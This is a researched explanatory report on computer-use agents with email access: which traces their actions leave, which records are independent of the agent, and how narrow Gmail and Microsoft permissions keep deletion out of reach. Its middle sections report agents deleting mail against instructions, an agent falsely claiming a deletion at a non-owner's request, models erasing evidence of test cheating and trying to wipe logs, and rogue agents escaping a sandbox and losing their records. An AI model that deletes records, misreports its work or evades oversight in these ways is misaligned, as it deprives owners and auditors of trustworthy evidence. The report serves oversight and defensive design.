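# Computer-use agents that can delete their own traces: keeping independent records of what they did

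## What an agent with account access leaves behind

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software for a user, by clicking and typing on a screen or by calling a service's tools. People give these agents access to email, calendars, shared files and accounting programs, where the agents read, send, move and delete things much as the user would. These actions leave traces, such as sent messages, history entries and log lines, that someone could later use to reconstruct what the agent did. Many of these traces are stored in the account the agent works in, so an agent with write access (permission to change, send, move or delete items, not just read them) can usually remove them, whether or not it has a reason to.

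In *What Did It Actually Do?*, Peng and Li (2026) interviewed users and practitioners about OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine. Participants often recognised that the agent was risky in general, but did not know specifically which resources it could reach or what changes might remain after it finished.

### Two ways into an account

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". On each pass through the loop, a language model chooses an action, the software around the model carries it out, and the result goes onto a list of messages that the model reads before it chooses again. The agent, or the software running it, uses that list to write the agent log, a record of the agent's steps.

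An agent that controls a browser looks at a screenshot, picks a spot, clicks or types, and looks again. It works in a session where the user has already signed in, so the website accepts each click as the user's own. *TClone* (2026) uses the term "ambient authority" to describe how an agent often inherits the privileges of the user or machine it controls. For example, the agent can empty the Trash folder if the user can.

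An agent that calls tools instead sends the service structured requests, such as a request to list unread messages or to send a reply. It does so under a grant, the set of permissions that the user or an administrator has given it. Each named permission in the grant, such as reading mail or sending it, is called a scope. ChatGPT can reach Gmail this way, and OpenAI's *Google app for ChatGPT data controls FAQ* advises administrators to review the scopes they have approved. The service can refuse a request outside the grant, so the agent's rights can be narrower than the user's.

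Agents that use tools used to be more reliable than agents that click. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) says that clicking works on more programs, including old ones that offer no tools, but that clicking agents often failed to complete their tasks. The gap has since narrowed. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026) compares the two methods on tasks from four competitions, with the same model and the same software operations. The scores were within four points of each other, and clicking scored higher in two of the four competitions. On that evidence, a firm can choose between the methods based on permissions and records.

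In practice, an agent may have both limited permissions through a connected app and a login to the same service's website. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* describes agents that use their own cloud computer and browser and whatever apps the user has connected. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reports that they can now also sign in to websites through a password manager. A narrow grant for a connected mail app does not limit what the agent can do once it has signed in to the mail website.

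### One message and its traces

The owner of a small firm might give an assistant access to the office mailbox to sort the inbox, answer routine mail and file invoices. (Current products already do similar work. In an OpenAI example reported by Engadget, an agent noticed that its user had forgotten to bill a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it once the user approved.) In one reply, the assistant might confirm to a supplier that the firm will pay an invoice by Friday.

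The mail service puts a copy of the reply in the Sent folder. The software that runs the assistant adds the step to the agent log, which may include a chat transcript, a list of tool calls or screenshots. If the assistant sent the reply through a browser, that browser has also recorded the pages visited, but it may not be the owner's browser. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the cloud browser keeps its data and sessions separate from the browser on the user's device. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes an extension that works in the user's existing Chrome profile. An owner who finds nothing in Chrome's history may therefore have checked the wrong browser, and an assistant that uses tool calls instead of a browser leaves no browser history. There may also be a notification, such as the email that many providers send after a sign-in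 from a new device.

The provider also records activity outside the mailbox, in an audit log of who did what and when. Google's *Gmail log events* lists sending and viewing among the events this log can record, and only an administrator with the right privilege can look them up. Microsoft's *Search the audit log* describes a similar restriction for Microsoft 365.

The servers that carry the message also record its delivery. In the running example in Zhao's *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), this server is a mail gateway that every external email must pass through. A small firm may not have its own gateway, but it can use its email provider's delivery records instead. Google's *Find messages with Email Log Search* explains how administrators can check these records for Gmail without seeing the contents of any message. Microsoft's equivalent, message trace, shows whether the service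 received, rejected, deferred or delivered a message. The supplier also has a copy of the message.

The table shows who controls each of these traces. Its retention periods, discussed in a later section, come from Google's *Data retention and lag times*, Microsoft's audit log page and Microsoft's *Run a message trace in the classic EAC in Exchange Online*.

| Trace | Who writes it | Who can change or delete it | Who can read it | How long it lasts | Within reach of an agent with the user's full rights? |
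|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy in the Sent folder | The mail service | The user; in some editions an administrator | The user; some administrators | Until someone deletes it | Yes |
| Agent log | The software that runs the agent | Often the user; otherwise whoever runs that software | The user; sometimes the vendor or an administrator | Varies by product, often until the user deletes it | Often |
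| Browser history | The browser the agent used | The user of that browser | The user of that browser | Until someone clears it or the browser drops it | Yes |
| Notification | The service that raises it | The user | The user | Until someone deletes or dismisses it | Yes |
| Provider's audit entry | The mail provider | At Google, no administrator; at Microsoft, an administrator can turn audit log search off | Administrators with an audit role | 6 months at Google; 180 days or one year at Microsoft | No, if the user is not an administrator |
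| Delivery record | The provider's mail servers, or the firm's gateway | The provider, or whoever runs the gateway | Administrators | 30 days at Google; 90 days at Microsoft | No, if the user does not run the gateway |
| Recipient's copy | The recipient's mail service | The recipient | The recipient | As long as the recipient keeps it | No, if the recipient is outside the firm |

The conditions in the last column matter in a small firm, where the owner is often also the administrator. An assistant working in the owner's session has administrator rights that nobody meant to give it. On Google, it still could not delete log events or shorten how long they are kept. On Microsoft, the owner's role may allow it to turn off audit log search for the whole organisation. Some Google editions also let administrators delete messages from users' mailboxes, so a colleague's copy of an email is less safe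 than an outside supplier's. The remedy is to run the assistant in an account without an administrator role.

### What makes a record independent

Zhao observes that whether anyone can trust a record depends on who wrote it and who could change it. The second and third columns of the table show this. An independent record is one that the agent under review does not write and cannot change or delete. Here, "agent" includes the software that runs it, because that software controls what goes into the log.

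The mail service writes the copy in the Sent folder, but the assistant can delete it, so it is not an independent record. The same is true of the browser history and the notification in the inbox. The agent log is not independent because the assistant writes it and can often delete it too. The provider's audit entry, the delivery record and the supplier's copy are all independent, provided that the assistant has no administrator rights. A record's independence therefore depends on the particular agent and the access it has been granted, and widening that access can destroy it.

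An independent record is also of little use if nobody can obtain it. The owner would have to ask the supplier for its copy, and needs administrator privileges to get the rest. Google has made access easier by opening Gmail log events to customers who lack the more expensive security investigation tool (*Updates to Gmail log events*, 2025). An independent record may still be incomplete. Google warns that in rare cases it may not report an event, so a missing entry is weaker evidence than a present one.

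Some vendors have made the agent log harder to alter. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) proposes a collector that keeps the log store and the signing key outside the tools the agent can call, and excludes any transcript the agent could rewrite. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* describes compliance logs stored as immutable files, for eligible customers. In an earlier OpenAI product, now retired, chats, browsing history and screenshots lasted until the user deleted them, and compliance logs showed conversations but not individual actions, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*. Immutable files are a clear improvement because they limit who can change the log, but they don't affect who writes it.

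Sending an email is a favourable case for independent records because the message has to leave through machines that the agent does not run. But when the assistant files an invoice in the wrong folder, there is no recipient and no new delivery to record. Zhao notes that, by default, only the agent's own log records each action.

### Reading only the mailbox, or only the agent's report

Suppose the supplier calls on Monday to say that the promised payment has not arrived, and the owner finds no such promise in the Sent folder. The assistant may never have sent one, it may have sent one and later deleted it along with other old mail, or a colleague may have deleted it. The folder looks the same in each case, and any person or agent with the user's rights can delete messages from it.

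Human intruders have for years deleted emails that could expose them. MITRE ATT&CK's *Indicator Removal* (2022), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, records that a group called APT42 deleted login notification emails and cleared the Sent folder, and that another, Scattered Spider, deleted emails warning users of suspicious activity. These cases show that a reviewer who looks only at a mailbox depends on whoever last controlled it to have left the evidence in place, though they are not evidence about how AI agents behave.

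The owner might ask the assistant instead, or read its log, but that still means relying on the assistant or the software that runs it. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited sixteen frameworks for building agents and found that in every one, only the software running the agent wrote the record. Such a record can mislead without anyone intending it. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call per reply. When the model sent several at once, the software rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. For this reason or one other, the records of 19 out of 28 runs in one set omitted tool calls without showing a gap, though everything they did contain was true.

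Careful reading does not reliably reveal altered records either. Dai and colleagues made one careful alteration in each of 115 records and showed the copies to AI models and to people. One model flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the untouched records. Another flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the untouched records. Majority votes among groups of three human readers caught 37% of the alterations. Having a second agent check the log may add less than it seems to. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) calls an audit built on self-reported logs "a narrative, not evidence", and argues that two agents on the same substrate, such as the same family of models, amount to one opinion when they agree.

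The assistant has full rights in the mailbox, so it can affect both the mailbox and its own report. Agreement between the two therefore proves little. The owner could check the delivery record for that morning to see whether a message went from the firm's account to the supplier, and the supplier's copy to see what promises it contained.

### Deleting, archiving and dismissing

An assistant that sorts an inbox routinely hides messages from its user as part of the task. How it hides them determines what remains on the service.

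Archiving removes a message from the inbox but keeps it intact in the account, where a search can still find it. If the assistant archives an unread payment reminder, the owner may well miss it, but the message remains in the account as evidence.

Deletion usually happens in stages. A soft delete hides an item but leaves it recoverable, typically by moving it to Trash, while a hard delete marks it for permanent erasure. An administrator can prevent that loss with a hold, which keeps items on the service even after the user deletes them. Without a hold, a record of the deletion may still outlast the message. Google's Email Log Search shows a message's labels and location, and whether someone deleted it after delivery. An administrator can use it to establish that the supplier's invoice arrived and was later deleted, but not what it contained. Google also cautions that administrators can search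 only for data in messages not yet deleted from Trash. This is a good reason to withhold permanent deletion from an agent before any other right.

An agent dismisses a notice when it closes a pop-up, swipes away a phone alert, or marks a warning as handled. The notice doesn't move to Trash, so there may be nothing to restore. The event behind the notice stays on record only if the service logged it separately. A pop-up has no delivery record because it was never sent as mail.

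An agent can do all this without intending to hide anything. In *RiOSWorld* (2025), a set of safety tests for computer-use agents, the agents often chose to close pop-ups by clicking the X, whatever the pop-up contained. In rare cases, an agent might also recognise a phishing email and move or delete it. Many users would be grateful for that, but a firm investigating who sent the email and who else received it would need the message back.

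## Evidence that agents delete records, by accident and on purpose

An agent may delete a message that its user wanted to keep for four reasons. It may have tidied too much. It may have lost or misread an instruction to leave the message alone. Someone may have asked it to delete the message, possibly a stranger whose text it read while working. Or the deletion may have helped it finish its task or get a better score. The mailbox can look the same in each case, but the remedies differ. For example, repeating an instruction may restrain an overeager agent, but it won't help much if the agent is following someone else's instructions.

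### Tidying that goes too far

Sorting a mailbox takes at least one judgment per message, so even a small error rate can produce many mistakes. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, quotes Shyamal Anadkat, a former applied AI engineer at OpenAI, who warned that a system with 95% accuracy at each step "becomes chaotic" over 20 steps. If the errors are independent, it gets all 20 steps right only about 36% of the time. Agents have improved since then, but one that judges 99.5% of messages correctly still gets about 20 wrong in a mailbox of 4,000. If it has permission to delete, some of those messages may end up in Trash.

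Agents also delete earlier versions of their own work. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on OpenClaw their own email accounts, file storage and chat channels, and watched them for two weeks. One agent, Ash, wrote a public post about its own conduct, creating and removing several versions before leaving the final one up. Nothing suggests that Ash was concealing anything, but anyone who wants to read the first version now needs a copy that someone else saved.

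An agent that tidies its workspace could also shorten the record of what it has done. The agents in this study kept daily logs that were nominally append-only, meaning that entries could be added but not changed or removed. In practice, the agents could modify any file in their workspace, including these logs and their own operating instructions.

### The lost instruction in Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment in Meta's superintelligence team, described the best-known case of a lost instruction in posts on X in February 2026. By her account, she had told her OpenClaw agent to go through an inbox, only suggest what to delete or archive, and wait for her approval. The agent did this for weeks on a test inbox, so she let it work on her real one. There it trashed and archived more than 200 messages without asking and ignored her commands to stop. Goldman reports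 that Yue had to run to the Mac mini hosting the agent "like I was defusing a bomb", and that she called the episode a "rookie mistake".

Yue blamed context compression. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and an agent's list of messages grows with every step. When the list gets too long, the software replaces the older part with a shorter summary. Yue's instruction to ask first was in the older part, and by her account the compression dropped it. The agent still had the job of sorting the inbox and permission to change it.

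The explanation fits OpenClaw's design as Shapira and colleagues describe it. Before compressing the context, the software prompts the agent to save important information in its memory files. An instruction can disappear if the agent doesn't save it and the summary omits it. OpenClaw also has configuration files that it gives the model on every turn, and an instruction in one of these would have been more likely to last. Even then, the model could have failed to follow the instruction, and the agent could have edited the file.

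This may also explain why the weeks of testing were falsely reassuring. A small test inbox may never produce enough text to trigger compression, so the fault could stay hidden however many runs succeeded. A firm that tries out an assistant on a sample mailbox should expect the same limitation.

Reports of the damage vary. Goldman writes that the agents deleted Yue's entire inbox, while the figure of 200 covers messages that the agent either trashed or archived. Whether a message was trashed or archived matters for recovery, since the archived messages never left the account. A mail provider's audit log could help establish what happened to each message, but not why. An investigator would need OpenClaw's own record of the model's input just before the first deletion to check Yue's explanation.

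### Deleting because someone asked

In another case, Ash reported a deletion that hadn't happened. One of the researchers, who had no authority over Ash, emailed it a made-up password and asked it to keep the secret. Ash later revealed that a secret existed, though not what it was, and the researcher asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, because its owner had not finished setting up the mail software.

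The researcher kept pressing. Ash looked for other ways and eventually proposed resetting the whole email account on its machine, which it called a "nuclear" option. It asked the researcher to confirm, and the researcher did so twice. Ash then wiped its local email setup and could no longer use its mail. It announced that the reset was complete and claimed that the secret was gone. But the reset had affected only Ash's machine, and the owner could still see the email on the website of Proton, the mail provider.

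A reviewer who had only the agent's report would have concluded that the email no longer existed. The provider still had a copy because Ash never had a working way to delete it. The request for confirmation did not protect the owner either, since it went to the person who wanted the email deleted. Shapira and colleagues found several other cases in which an agent reported finishing a task but the state of the system contradicted the report.

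Like Ash, other agents in the study helped people who were not their owners, carrying out most requests that did not look harmful. After some pressure, Ash also gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with that person. A request to delete an old thread can look just as harmless. In the small firm from the earlier example, it might come from a colleague, or from the supplier during an ordinary exchange.

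The request to delete might also come from text that someone has planted in a document, web page or email for the agent to read, which security researchers call prompt injection. If the agent treats this text as an instruction, it can have the same effect as a request in the chat. However, Shapira and colleagues list a prompt injection sent by broadcast among the attempts that failed. After a deletion of this kind, a reviewer needs both the planted text and the deleted message, because the agent's owner may never have seen either.

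Sometimes the person with authority over the agent benefits from losing the records. *AI Agents Cover Fraud and Crime* (2026) examines agents asked to follow company instructions or protect the company's interests, even against the law or people's wellbeing. In its simulated company, most of the 16 models suppressed evidence for the company's profit, though some resisted. The setting was artificial, but the result is relevant to a firm's outside auditors and regulators. They cannot assume that the owner wanted the records kept, and a log that the owner controls would not be independent for them.

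### Removal that helps the agent's own task

AI companies train and test models on graded tasks, and a model can sometimes get a good grade by taking a forbidden shortcut. It could lose that grade if the grader finds a record of the shortcut, so an agent could benefit from deleting the record, whether or not models can have motives.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta in February and March 2026. Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026) reports that one of them, an internal OpenAI model, was told to use a particular piece of software for a task. It worked out its answer without that software, then inserted code to erase the evidence of how it had done so. METR later tested GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest flagship model. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol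 cheats on software tests* reports that the model used faults in the test setup to get answers it was not meant to see, then tried to hide what it had done. METR's estimate of how long a task the model could handle ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating.

In late August 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had sometimes tried to erase or modify their activity logs during internal tests, according to The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says*. The attempts failed, which is reassuring about those logs, but it is harder to tell how many attempts there were because a company can count only the ones it notices.

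So far, agents that misbehaved have usually left a good deal of evidence. In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and coordinated the attack through an improvised message board. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining what the agents did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 surviving messages and about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators judged that about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed had been falsified in places, all on a small scale.

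That is enough accurate material to reconstruct a large incident, because an investigator can compare many transcripts. It is less useful to someone who has a single transcript and needs to know whether one entry in it is true. The 7% figure should not be applied to commercial assistants, because the model that mainly drove the incident was an internal research prototype that OpenAI had not intended to release, according to the company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

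Surviving evidence also has to reach someone who understands it. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet against the rules. The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to the July 5 incident, weeks later, did not know about the board or understand the significance of the agents' communications.

METR judged that agents as of February and March 2026 could not have hidden a large rogue operation from an active investigation by the company, but it expected this to become less certain as models improved. It found the obviousness of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating somewhat reassuring because it thought people would probably notice more serious misbehaviour too. If later models appeared to misbehave much less, METR would worry more that they had learned to avoid detection. Fewer visible deletions would therefore be hard to interpret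 without records that the agents could not have altered or deleted.

### The records missing from the Asymmetric investigation

On 1 October 2026, the digital forensics firm Asymmetric Security reported on a case in which important records were missing. In *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) spent 48 hours using only publicly available data to examine the activity of OpenAI agents that had targeted the Australian government and other organisations between March and September.

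The agents seem to have started with ordinary research, such as looking up Australian health and prescription statistics, possibly as part of an evaluation. They were working in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to limit their access. When they struggled to get the information, they used outside services to get around the limits. Some of these services publish records of what their users do, and the investigators reconstructed much of the agents' activity from those records.

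Other records had disappeared or were not public. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI's runaway agents covered their tracks while targeting govt websites* (2026) reports that from mid-June the agents created private accounts on one of the services, which limited what outsiders could see. They also sent some results through a messaging service that discards messages within hours. The Straits Times adds that they set up temporary email inboxes, one of which deleted itself after two days.

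These gaps are why Majid and colleagues could not rule out access to sensitive data. In some cases they could see that data had moved but not what it contained. As far as the firm knew, everything the agents obtained from unreleased test versions of websites was already public. In the surviving records, it found attempts to open configuration files and extract extra database records, but no evidence that any had succeeded. Those records can't show whether the activity in the missing ones was equally harmless. There was some reason for concern, because OpenAI had just apologised to the Australian government after agents reached non-public information in a breach of its Medicare health program (Smalley, 2026, *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*).

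The firm concluded that some of the agents' tactics left records erased or inaccessible. Its co-founder Pippa Thompson said that the agents might have been using the tools deliberately to hide what they did. But according to ABC Color's *La IA de OpenAI extrajo datos de empresas y agencias gubernamentales* (2026), the firm could not tell whether this was intentional or a fault caused by the constraints of a test exercise. Several headlines went further than the firm and described the agents as covering their tracks.

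The details support either reading. An agent that wanted to hide its activity might well choose a private account and a service that discards its messages. But accounts on these services could also unlock extra features, and the agents may have used the messaging service because their tools could not download the data directly. In that case, losing the records was a side effect of doing the task. The agents did not have to delete anything, since the services discarded or hid the records by default.

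To learn more about intent, the investigators wanted the agents' reasoning, the text a model writes while working through a problem. The Indian Express reports that they also called for an analysis of transcripts, tool calls, the targeted websites' internal logs and other records held by the outside services. The reasoning could be especially useful if it contained an explicit plan to hide something. But the agent writes its own reasoning, so it isn't an independent record, and the absence of such a plan would not prove that the agent had none. The websites' logs could show what data left their servers, which would answer the question about sensitive data even if nobody established the intent.

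### Other ways a record goes missing

People delete agents' traces too. In June, an agent posted a message on a wiki asking for help with the Australian statistics. A wiki administrator later deleted the message, but Majid and colleagues could reproduce it because another website had kept a copy. Someone who saw only that a message was missing, and knew that agents had used the wiki, might have blamed an agent for deleting it.

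Records can also be missing without anyone deleting them. In February 2026, OpenAI moved part of its API. A setting was missing after the move, so the affected part stopped sending entries to customers' audit logs. An unrelated fault had disrupted the monitoring that might have caught this, and OpenAI learned of the problem from a customer.

Which messages are missing can help narrow down the cause. If 200 newsletters, receipts and old threads disappear within a few minutes, the assistant more likely sorted too aggressively or lost an instruction than tried to hide one mistake. If the only missing message is the one in which the assistant promised a payment that the firm never approved, the owner has more reason to be suspicious. Even then, a colleague might have deleted it or asked the assistant to do so. The owner would need to check the chat history for a request and the provider's audit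 log for when the message was deleted and which account deleted it. Human intruders also delete messages selectively, especially security alerts, so the owner should check for unfamiliar sign-ins before blaming the assistant.

### How often it happens

There is not yet a good estimate of how often agents delete records in ordinary office use. Yue described only one inbox. Shapira and colleagues asked twenty researchers to try to break their agents, but their stated aim was to show that the vulnerabilities existed, not to measure failure rates. The attempts to erase logs at OpenAI took place in internal tests, where grading may give an agent a reason to erase logs that an office assistant does not have. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) warn that tests of whether AI systems covertly pursue their own goals can bring out behaviour that may not occur in real use,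 and they argue for collecting real incidents instead.

A collection of real incidents is useful, but it doesn't give a rate either, because it leaves out deletions that nobody noticed and the many days when an assistant sorted the mail without trouble. To find the rate for its own assistant, a firm would have to take every deletion in the provider's audit log over some period, work out which ones the assistant made, and ask the mailbox's owner which of those messages they would have kept. The firm would then know how often the assistant deletes something it shouldn't, but rarely why.

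## Choosing permissions that leave out deletion

An agent without permission to delete records cannot delete them, whether it is overeager, obeying a stranger's email, or trying to hide a shortcut it took. The restriction also still applies if an instruction drops out of the agent's context, as Summer Yue's instruction to ask first apparently did.

The owner lists the agent's tasks, works out which operations each task needs, and picks the smallest grant of permissions that covers them. The owner then lists what an agent with that grant could still remove or hide. This step is necessary because services bundle operations, so a scope chosen for one task may also allow something that no task needs.

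### Gmail's scopes for the example assistant

The small firm's assistant sorts the inbox, answers routine mail and files invoices. Answering mail requires searching, reading and sending messages. Sorting also requires labelling and archiving them. Filing invoices requires reading attachments and either labelling the message or saving a copy to a shared drive, which needs a separate permission. None of these tasks requires permanent deletion. The assistant doesn't strictly need to move messages to Trash either, because it can archive unwanted newsletters.

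Gmail's scopes do not match these divisions exactly. The table's descriptions of what each scope allows come from Google's list for developers, and its last column gives the result of the owner's final step.

| Gmail scope | What it allows | Can the agent remove mail? | What the agent could still hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | View messages and settings | No | Nothing in the mailbox |
| Send | Send mail on the user's behalf | No | Nothing in the mailbox |
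| Compose | Manage drafts and send mail | Drafts only | A draft that nobody sent |
| Modify | Read, compose, send, label, archive and move to Trash | Yes, but not permanently | Any message, for as long as nobody looks in the archive or Trash |
| Settings | Change settings and filters | Not directly | Future messages, through a filter |
| Full access | Read, compose, send and permanently delete all mail | Yes, permanently | Any message, for good |

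An assistant needs only the read-only and send scopes to read and answer email. With only those two, it cannot change or delete the copies of its replies in the Sent folder, so the folder is an independent record of what it sent. If the owner wants to check replies before they are sent, the assistant needs the compose scope to save drafts. But compose also permits sending, so the scope alone doesn't guarantee that a person sees a draft before the assistant sends it.

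An assistant that sorts messages in Gmail needs the modify scope, which also lets it move them to Trash. Gmail has no version of this scope that allows archiving but not trashing. The firm can accept that risk, because messages in Trash are recoverable for a time, or it can choose not to have the assistant sort messages.

Google tells developers to request full Gmail access only if their app must delete mail immediately and permanently, since narrower scopes cover everything else. An owner can therefore turn down an assistant that asks for full access. Veryfront's ready-made Gmail connection for agents works without it. The connection requests the modify scope and provides a reversible Trash tool but no permanent deletion.

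Google also rates scopes as non-sensitive, sensitive or restricted, but these ratings reflect how widely an app can reach user data, so they don't show whether a scope allows deletion. The read-only scope is rated restricted, the same as full access, while the send scope is rated sensitive.

Li, Tian and Jin (2026), in *OAuthHub*, examined 62 apps that connect to Google accounts and judged from the apps' descriptions that 50 requested more access than their functions required. Developers often had little choice because the available scopes were too broad. For example, a travel feature that needed only flight confirmations had to request access to all of the user's email. Most providers let an app keep its access until the access has gone unused for six months, so the owner should revoke access for any assistant the firm no longer uses.

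Microsoft Graph, the interface through which apps reach Microsoft 365, divides mail permissions differently. Mail.Read and Mail.Send roughly match Gmail's read-only and send scopes, and MailboxSettings.ReadWrite matches the settings scope. But a single permission, Mail.ReadWrite, covers creating, changing and deleting messages, and an app needs it even to save a draft. A firm on Microsoft 365 can therefore allow an assistant to read and send mail but not delete it. If the firm also wants the assistant to save drafts or sort mail, it has to prevent deletion another way.

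### Google's tool server for agents

One such means is a tool server, which sits between the agent and the mailbox and offers the agent a fixed list of operations. Many of these servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI systems use outside tools. According to *agent tools and security updates for workspace developers* (Google, 2026), Google began rolling out an MCP server for Workspace, its suite of office services, on 1 May 2026. Smith (2026), in *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers*, reports that eight such servers became generally available on 24 November. Touil (2026), in *Google Requires AI Agents to Use MCP for Gmail Data in 2027*, explains that Google's terms require AI agents to use these servers instead of the ordinary Gmail interface from 1 February 2027.

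Google's *MCP Reference* describes ten tools for the Gmail server. Four search or list items, one creates a draft, and five create, add or remove labels. None sends or deletes mail, so a draft stays unsent until the user reviews and sends it.

That list is already growing. On 27 November, Kowalski (2026) reported in *Google documents seven new Gmail MCP operations* that the additions include sending, replying and forwarding. Smith notes that Google reserves the sending tools for partners for now. An assistant from a partner company may therefore have tools that another assistant on the same server lacks. The owner or an administrator can ask the server for its current list, and should ask again after an update.

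Even the original ten tools allow more than their names suggest. In Gmail, the inbox, Trash, spam and unread status are all labels, and according to Google's reference, agents can use these system labels with the label tools. An assistant without a delete tool can therefore still archive a message, mark it as read, or move it to spam or Trash. A label on a whole thread also applies to messages that arrive in it later, so one mistaken label could hide a supplier's next reply. Google warns in its setup instructions for the server that AI applications connected through it can "read, modify, and delete data" in the account.

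The server doesn't let the agent delete messages permanently. An owner who also wants to stop the agent from moving messages to Trash can switch off the label tools, if the agent's software allows it. The agent can still search, read and draft.

The scopes the server requests do not reliably show what its tools can do. The setup instructions list the read-only and compose scopes. Compose permits sending, although none of the generally available tools can send messages. The tools can change labels on messages, which neither scope's description mentions. The owner therefore has to read both the list of scopes and the list of tools.

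Google has also published a much broader tool. Techzine's *Google CLI simplifies Workspace for AI agents* describes a command-line program that gives agents access to nearly all of Workspace. Google offers it as a developer example, without official support. The program builds its commands from Google's current list of functions each time it runs, so new functions appear without an update. An owner who has reviewed the commands therefore can't assume that the review still covers them all months later, and has to limit the agent through the scopes in the grant.

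### When there is no smallest grant

The owner's third step, picking the smallest sufficient grant, assumes that a smallest one exists. Xu (2026) checked this assumption in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, using the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. The tables cover 22,305 pairings of permissions with Microsoft Graph operations and 23,852 Google operations.

Xu treats a task *T* as a set of operations and a grant *F* as a set of scopes. The grant's footprint, *A(F)*, is the set of all operations that those scopes allow. A grant is sufficient if its footprint covers the whole task (*T* ⊆ *A(F)*). One grant is smaller than another only if its footprint lies entirely inside the other's, and a sufficient grant is minimal if no other sufficient grant is smaller. A task can have more than one minimal grant, each allowing something that the others do not, in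 which case no grant is the smallest.

This was true of 29.8% to 33.3% of the Microsoft Graph tasks, depending on the type of authorisation, and of 3.2% of the Google tasks built around a single type of resource. Xu suggests that Google does better because its scopes are finer. The tasks came from grouping related operations in the tables, so the percentages do not measure how often a working assistant would run into the problem. The 33.3% figure also comes from only 24 tasks.

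One of Xu's examples is an agent that manages a firm's app registrations, the entries that describe which applications can connect to its Microsoft services. A single broad permission is enough for this job, and it allows 243 operations, 153 of which change something. Two narrower permissions are also enough, and together they allow 297 operations, only 20 of which change anything. This favors the narrower pair if the main aim is to protect records, though an agent with those permissions could read more of the firm's data.

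Vendor ratings do not settle such cases. Microsoft rates the privilege level of most Graph permissions from 1 to 4. Two permissions that would each let an agent list and create permission grants are both rated 4, although one covers 355 operations and the other 11. Xu therefore compared grants on four measures: how many operations they include, how many of those change something, how many services they reach, and whether they include administrative functions. At least two of these measures ranked the grants in opposite orders for 28.7% of the incomparable Google pairs and 15.7–23.4% of the Microsoft pairs in the two main modes.

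None of the four measures counts deletions separately from other changes. Adding a label and erasing a message each count as one change, although they affect a later investigation very differently. An owner choosing between two minimal grants should look at which changes each grant allows, as well as how many.

Xu also gave the choice to six AI models. In one test, every option was minimal. The models picked the option with the fewest operations 54.6% of the time when they saw only the permission names, and 79.9% of the time when they also saw how many operations each option allowed. In another test, Xu included grants that were larger than necessary and told the models to add as little authority as possible. They chose a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. But in 22.1% of decisions, they passed over an option that was at least as good on all four measures and better on at least one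 than the one they chose. An owner could reasonably let a model remove excessive grants, but should see the remaining options before approving one, as Xu recommends.

### What agents do with rights they don't need

Xu's models had a short list of options and an instruction to take as little as possible. Models often take more when they have a long list of tools and no such instruction. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FORTIS*, ranked skills and tools at five levels of privilege, from viewing folder counts to bulk operations across a mailbox, and hid the ranks from the ten models they tested. (A skill here is a written module that tells an agent how to do a kind of task and what it may use.)

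In the first email test, each model had to choose one of 20 skills for a request, and the models failed on 32.0% to 53.5% of the requests. In the second test, they received a skill with written limits and chose from 62 email tools, and they failed on 37.4% to 66.0%. In most failures, the model chose too much privilege, and the rest were empty or unusable answers. The models only named the tools they would use, so the tests measured their choices without measuring any damage.

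The design of the tools partly explains this. A narrow tool that counts messages must be given a folder and an account, while a broad one that summarises the whole inbox needs no details, so the broad tool is easier to use. Li and colleagues concluded that the models treated written limits as advice, and that something outside the model has to enforce them.

Agents are more likely to use a more powerful tool than they need after an ordinary tool fails. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models in 544 scenarios, each with three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones. Any of the six could do the job, but the ordinary tools sometimes returned a temporary error. Six models used a powerful tool too early in more than 30% of scenarios, while the three best did so in less than 10%. GPT-5.2, one of those three, used a powerful tool immediately in only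 five scenarios, but did so in another 13 after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two. An office assistant will meet many temporary errors, so a trial without them may make it look better than it is.

Telling the models which tools are powerful helps somewhat. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the 544 scenarios on eight models with a privilege label on every tool. Premature use of the powerful tools fell by up to 19.3 percentage points. Labels with irrelevant information did not have this effect, so the improvement did not come just from longer descriptions. On most models, though, the privilege labels mainly delayed use of the powerful tools until the ordinary ones had failed. Combining the labels with an instruction to use minimal privilege worked better, but even the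 best configuration finished only 51.1% of scenarios without a powerful tool.

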